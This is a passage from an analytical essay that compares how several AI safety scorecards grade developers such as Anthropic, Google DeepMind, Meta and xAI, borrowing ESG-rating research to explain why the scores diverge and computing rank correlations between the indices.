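| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Winter 2025 | 0–4.3 | 2.67 (C+) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.08 (C) | 1.10 (D) | 1.17 (D) |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Summer 2026 | 0–4.3 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |

The Atlas row has gaps because Mamirov and colleagues name only some providers' scores in their text.

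These grades come from different times. Almost eleven months separate the AI Lab Watch figures from the evidence cutoff of the latest AI Safety Index. xAI's F is from Summer 2026, so its D from Winter 2025 is the fairer comparison with the Atlas's 80%.

The scales differ too. The institute gave Anthropic 2.66, which is 62% of the maximum and nearly double the 34% that SaferAI gave it. SaferAI's researchers deliberately use standards they call "aspirational", so the gap doesn't mean that the institute's reviewers think better of Anthropic. Comparing the order of companies is safer than comparing their scores.

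### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. For credit ratings, the correlation is 0.99.

Scorecards can disagree about the same developer because they differ in scope (which subjects a rater covers), measurement (how the rater scores a subject), or weight (how much the subject counts). Changing any of these can change a score, such as Report B's 45% average for adequacy with equal weights.

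| Source of disagreement | What another grader does differently | Report B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Leaves out external testing | 30% |
| Measurement | Gives the cyber section 50% instead of 90% | 35% |
| Weight | Gives biology 45%, loss of control 35%, and the other two 10% each | 18% |

To separate these effects in real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They created a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same attribute, such as labor practices. They then averaged each agency's indicators within a category to score each firm.

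Next, they used regression to estimate how each agency combined its category scores into an overall rating. The estimated rules fitted the real ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy. Putting every rating in the same form let them break down the disagreement by source. Measurement contributed 56%, scope 38% and weight only 6%.

Weights affect Report B's total much more because its category scores range from 0% to 90%. A firm with similar scores in every category would get nearly the same total under any weights.

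Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a firm highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for the firm and the category. An agency's general opinion of a firm may therefore affect the scores it gives the firm in specific categories.

The split depends on how broadly the researchers define a category. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies, and scope would have explained all of the disagreement. They got consistent results with a different set of categories, which makes their original choice less worrying.

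### Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. (Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's AI Lab Watch score as 20%, one point below the July 2025 figure.)

Stelling and colleagues say that they graded explicit commitments in safety frameworks, while other scorecards also count safety research and model cards. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's on risk modeling (working out how a model could lead to a particular harm) and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

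The scores on AI Lab Watch support the point about scope. Weighted by category, the gap between the two companies totals 16.4 points. Risk assessment accounts for 7.6 of those points and safety research for 3.9, together about 70% of the gap. Companies mostly describe this work outside their frameworks, and SaferAI no longer considers material outside the frameworks.

SaferAI's first ratings, which drew on all public documents, placed Google DeepMind above Meta. TIME reported that SaferAI rated Google DeepMind's risk management "weak" and Meta's "very weak". The next assessment used a narrower evidence rule and reversed the order. The companies' documents had also changed by then, so the rule may not be the only reason for the reversal.

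Different weights can't explain the disagreement. Meta scored below Google DeepMind in all seven AI Lab Watch categories, so no set of weights could put it ahead. In SaferAI's ratings, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta if the weight on risk treatment rose from 25% to more than about 34%. But Google DeepMind's largest lead in any dimension is 7 points, on risk treatment, so no reweighting could produce a 16-point gap.

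Meta came out ahead of Google DeepMind overall mainly because it scored 6 points more on risk analysis and evaluation and 4 points more on governance. SaferAI's explanation is incomplete because Meta's better monitoring commitments count toward risk treatment, where Google DeepMind still scored higher, 27% to 20%.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers use SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, but they still disagreed with SaferAI about the same frameworks, which a difference in scope also can't explain. In the Winter 2025 edition of the institute's index, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ for their frameworks, while Meta got a D+. SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind 14 points below Anthropic and almost level with Meta.

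The institute's reviewers may have minded discretionary wording less than SaferAI's researchers did. They may also have had a better general opinion of Google DeepMind, which would be an example of the rater effect. Outsiders can't test either explanation without the individual reviewers' grades. In the Summer 2026 edition, the gap shrank to a C against a C-, after both companies revised their frameworks.

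### xAI's 80%, 14 and F

Both the Atlas and the transparency index measure what developers disclose, so their disagreement about xAI is the most surprising in the table. Timing may explain part of it. Wan and colleagues had finalized the index's scores by October 2025, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed xAI's November model card for Grok 4.1 for the Atlas. xAI couldn't have received credit for that card in the index, although both papers came out in December.

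The two projects also cover different topics. In the index, 70 of the 100 indicators concern either the resources used to build a model or what happens after its release. They include water use, data workers' pay and the largest government contracts. The most similar sections of the Atlas, on training data, hardware and software, and intended use, make up only 30% of its total. xAI also didn't prepare its own report for the index, which probably lowered its score on the indicators about resources.

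If the index had covered only its 30 indicators on the model itself, xAI would have scored at most 47%, because it earned 14 points in total.

A similar calculation sets a limit on the effect of weights. The Atlas gives 49% of its total to risks, safety evaluations and mitigations, while the index has ten indicators on risks and mitigations, worth 10%. If xAI had earned all ten of those points, it would have earned four of the other 90. Giving the ten indicators the Atlas's 49% would then raise its score to about 51%:

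$$0.49 \times \frac{10}{10} + 0.51 \times \frac{4}{90} \approx 0.51$$

Shifting weight between these two groups of indicators can't raise xAI's score any further. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the projects graded different documents and differ in how generously they give credit.

For example, the Atlas gives credit more readily than the index for describing a model's input and output types. A developer can earn 2% for the inputs and another 2% for the outputs. In the index, both are part of the all-or-nothing indicator on basic model properties, and Stanford CRFM reports that xAI didn't earn that point.

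The Atlas also gives some credit for vague statements, but partial credit alone can't produce an 80% score. If "mentioned" items earn half credit, a developer needs "detailed" ratings on items worth at least 60% of the total to reach 80%. The language models that did the rating must have rated most of xAI's documentation as substantive. Without a human check, it is hard to know whether those ratings were right.

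xAI's grades in the AI Safety Index are easier to reconcile with the Atlas, because the institute's reviewers judge safety practices as well as disclosure. In Winter 2025, xAI's best domain was Information Sharing, where it got a C, level with Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. AI Lab Watch shows the same pattern. xAI scored 28% for sharing information about risks, more than double Google DeepMind's 13%, and that one category supplied about three quarters of its 3% total.

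When the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in Summer 2026, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also criticized xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could do AI research, and for having no procedure that ties release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A developer could earn high marks in the Atlas by describing a weak testing program in detail, so the 80% doesn't contradict the F, but it is much harder to reconcile with the 14.

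### How much of the split anyone can estimate

Berg and colleagues' method would work only partly for AI scorecards, because graders publish different amounts of detail.

| Part | What graders publish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lists of criteria or categories | A common set of topics to sort them into |
| Weight | Weights for SaferAI, AI Lab Watch, the Atlas and the transparency index | The AI Safety Index reviewers' weights within each domain |
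| Measurement | Scores on each criterion from SaferAI and the transparency index | Enough topics that both of them score, and scores for single indicators in the AI Safety Index |

Scope is the easiest part to study. A researcher could sort the scorecards' criteria into topics such as cyber testing, model theft and whistleblowing, then count how many topics each pair shares.

Most AI graders publish their weights, so researchers wouldn't need to estimate them. The AI Safety Index is the exception, but regression couldn't recover its weights. Berg and colleagues had data on 924 firms, while the index grades only nine companies on 37 indicators. Even if the institute published a score for every indicator, countless sets of weights would fit its grades equally well.

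Measurement is the hardest part of the disagreement to estimate. For example, SaferAI and the transparency index both score measures against model theft, but SaferAI scores commitments in a framework and the index scores public disclosure of the measures. Someone would have to decide whether these are two measurements of one subject or two subjects, and that decision alone could move much of the disagreement from measurement to scope.

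The ESG shares of 56%, 38% and 6% therefore don't apply to AI scorecards. Scope probably matters more than it does for ESG ratings, because some AI scorecards grade promises, some disclosure and some practices. Weight's small share of the disagreement seems more likely to hold, at least in the two cases above.

### How similar are the rankings?

The Winter 2025 AI Safety Index and the 2025 transparency index came out in the same month and have seven companies in common. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly they rank those companies. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The calculation starts with *d*, the difference between each company's two ranks.

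| Company | Rank, Future of Life Institute | Rank, Wan and colleagues | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | −3 | 9 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **16** |

With *n* = 7 companies, the correlation is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.71$$

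This correlation suggests fairly strong agreement, but seven companies are too few to show how strong it is. If both rankings were random, a correlation at least this high would occur about 4% of the time. The approximate 95% range for the correlation runs from just below zero to about 0.95, so there could be almost no agreement or nearly perfect agreement. The companies also aren't a random sample, so even that range understates the uncertainty.

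All of the agreement comes from both graders putting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the top three. Among the other four companies, the correlation is −0.4. Those four scored within 0.19 points of each other on the AI Safety Index, less than one step on its letter scale, so their order means little.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both grade six of the same companies, including Microsoft, and their rank correlation is about 0.81. They disagree over Meta and Google DeepMind, but their rankings are broadly similar. A comparison of six companies is even weaker evidence than a comparison of seven.

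### Unreliable grades or different questions?

These conflicts may mean that the grades are unreliable. If two groups can score one company's disclosures at 80% and 14%, a regulator would be unwise to act on either number. The ESG study supports this concern, because the largest share of the disagreement was over how to measure the same attribute. Berg and colleagues add that conflicting ratings weaken companies' incentive to improve. For example, xAI could cite the Atlas and ignore the index.

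Stelling and colleagues take the opposite view, that their ratings and the others "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different aspects of safety practice. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, 2025), a later summary of the ESG research, gives a reason to expect lasting disagreement. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will default, but ESG raters have no single measurable outcome to predict, and neither do AI safety graders.

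But without an outcome to check scores against, any grader with a badly designed measure could also claim to be answering a different question. A fairer test is to compare two scorecards on the narrowest subject they share, using the same documents from the same date. If the disagreement disappears, the overall grades measured different things. If it remains, at least one grader needs to explain its scoring.

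By this test, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch mostly answered different questions about Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute's reviewers and SaferAI genuinely disagree about the two companies' frameworks, though they may not have used identical evidence. Applying the test to xAI would require running the Atlas's software on the documents that the transparency index used and having people check the results.

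Requiring every grader to use one rubric would remove the conflict without making any grade more accurate. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that firms could manipulate. They also find that the ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. The 2025 summary favors standardizing what firms disclose. That would also help AI graders, because fewer of their disagreements would come from finding different documents.

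Until then, readers can choose a scorecard based on what they want to know. SaferAI's ratings suit questions about what a company has promised, and the transparency index suits questions about how a model was built and how people use it. The AI Safety Index is better for finding an expert panel's opinion of a company's safety practices. In each case, the scores for a single domain or criterion will be more useful than the total.

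Averaging the scorecards is a mistake. xAI's four percentage-style scores of 80, 14, 16 and 3 average about 28, which doesn't describe its promises, disclosures or practices. Agreement between scorecards with different methods is more informative. Anthropic scored highest on every scorecard in the table that scored all five companies separately, although those scorecards share some evidence.

When two grades conflict as badly as xAI's do, the best source is the developer's own documents. A reader could check whether the Grok 4.1 card includes the model's size, its main sources of training data and the results of its safety tests.
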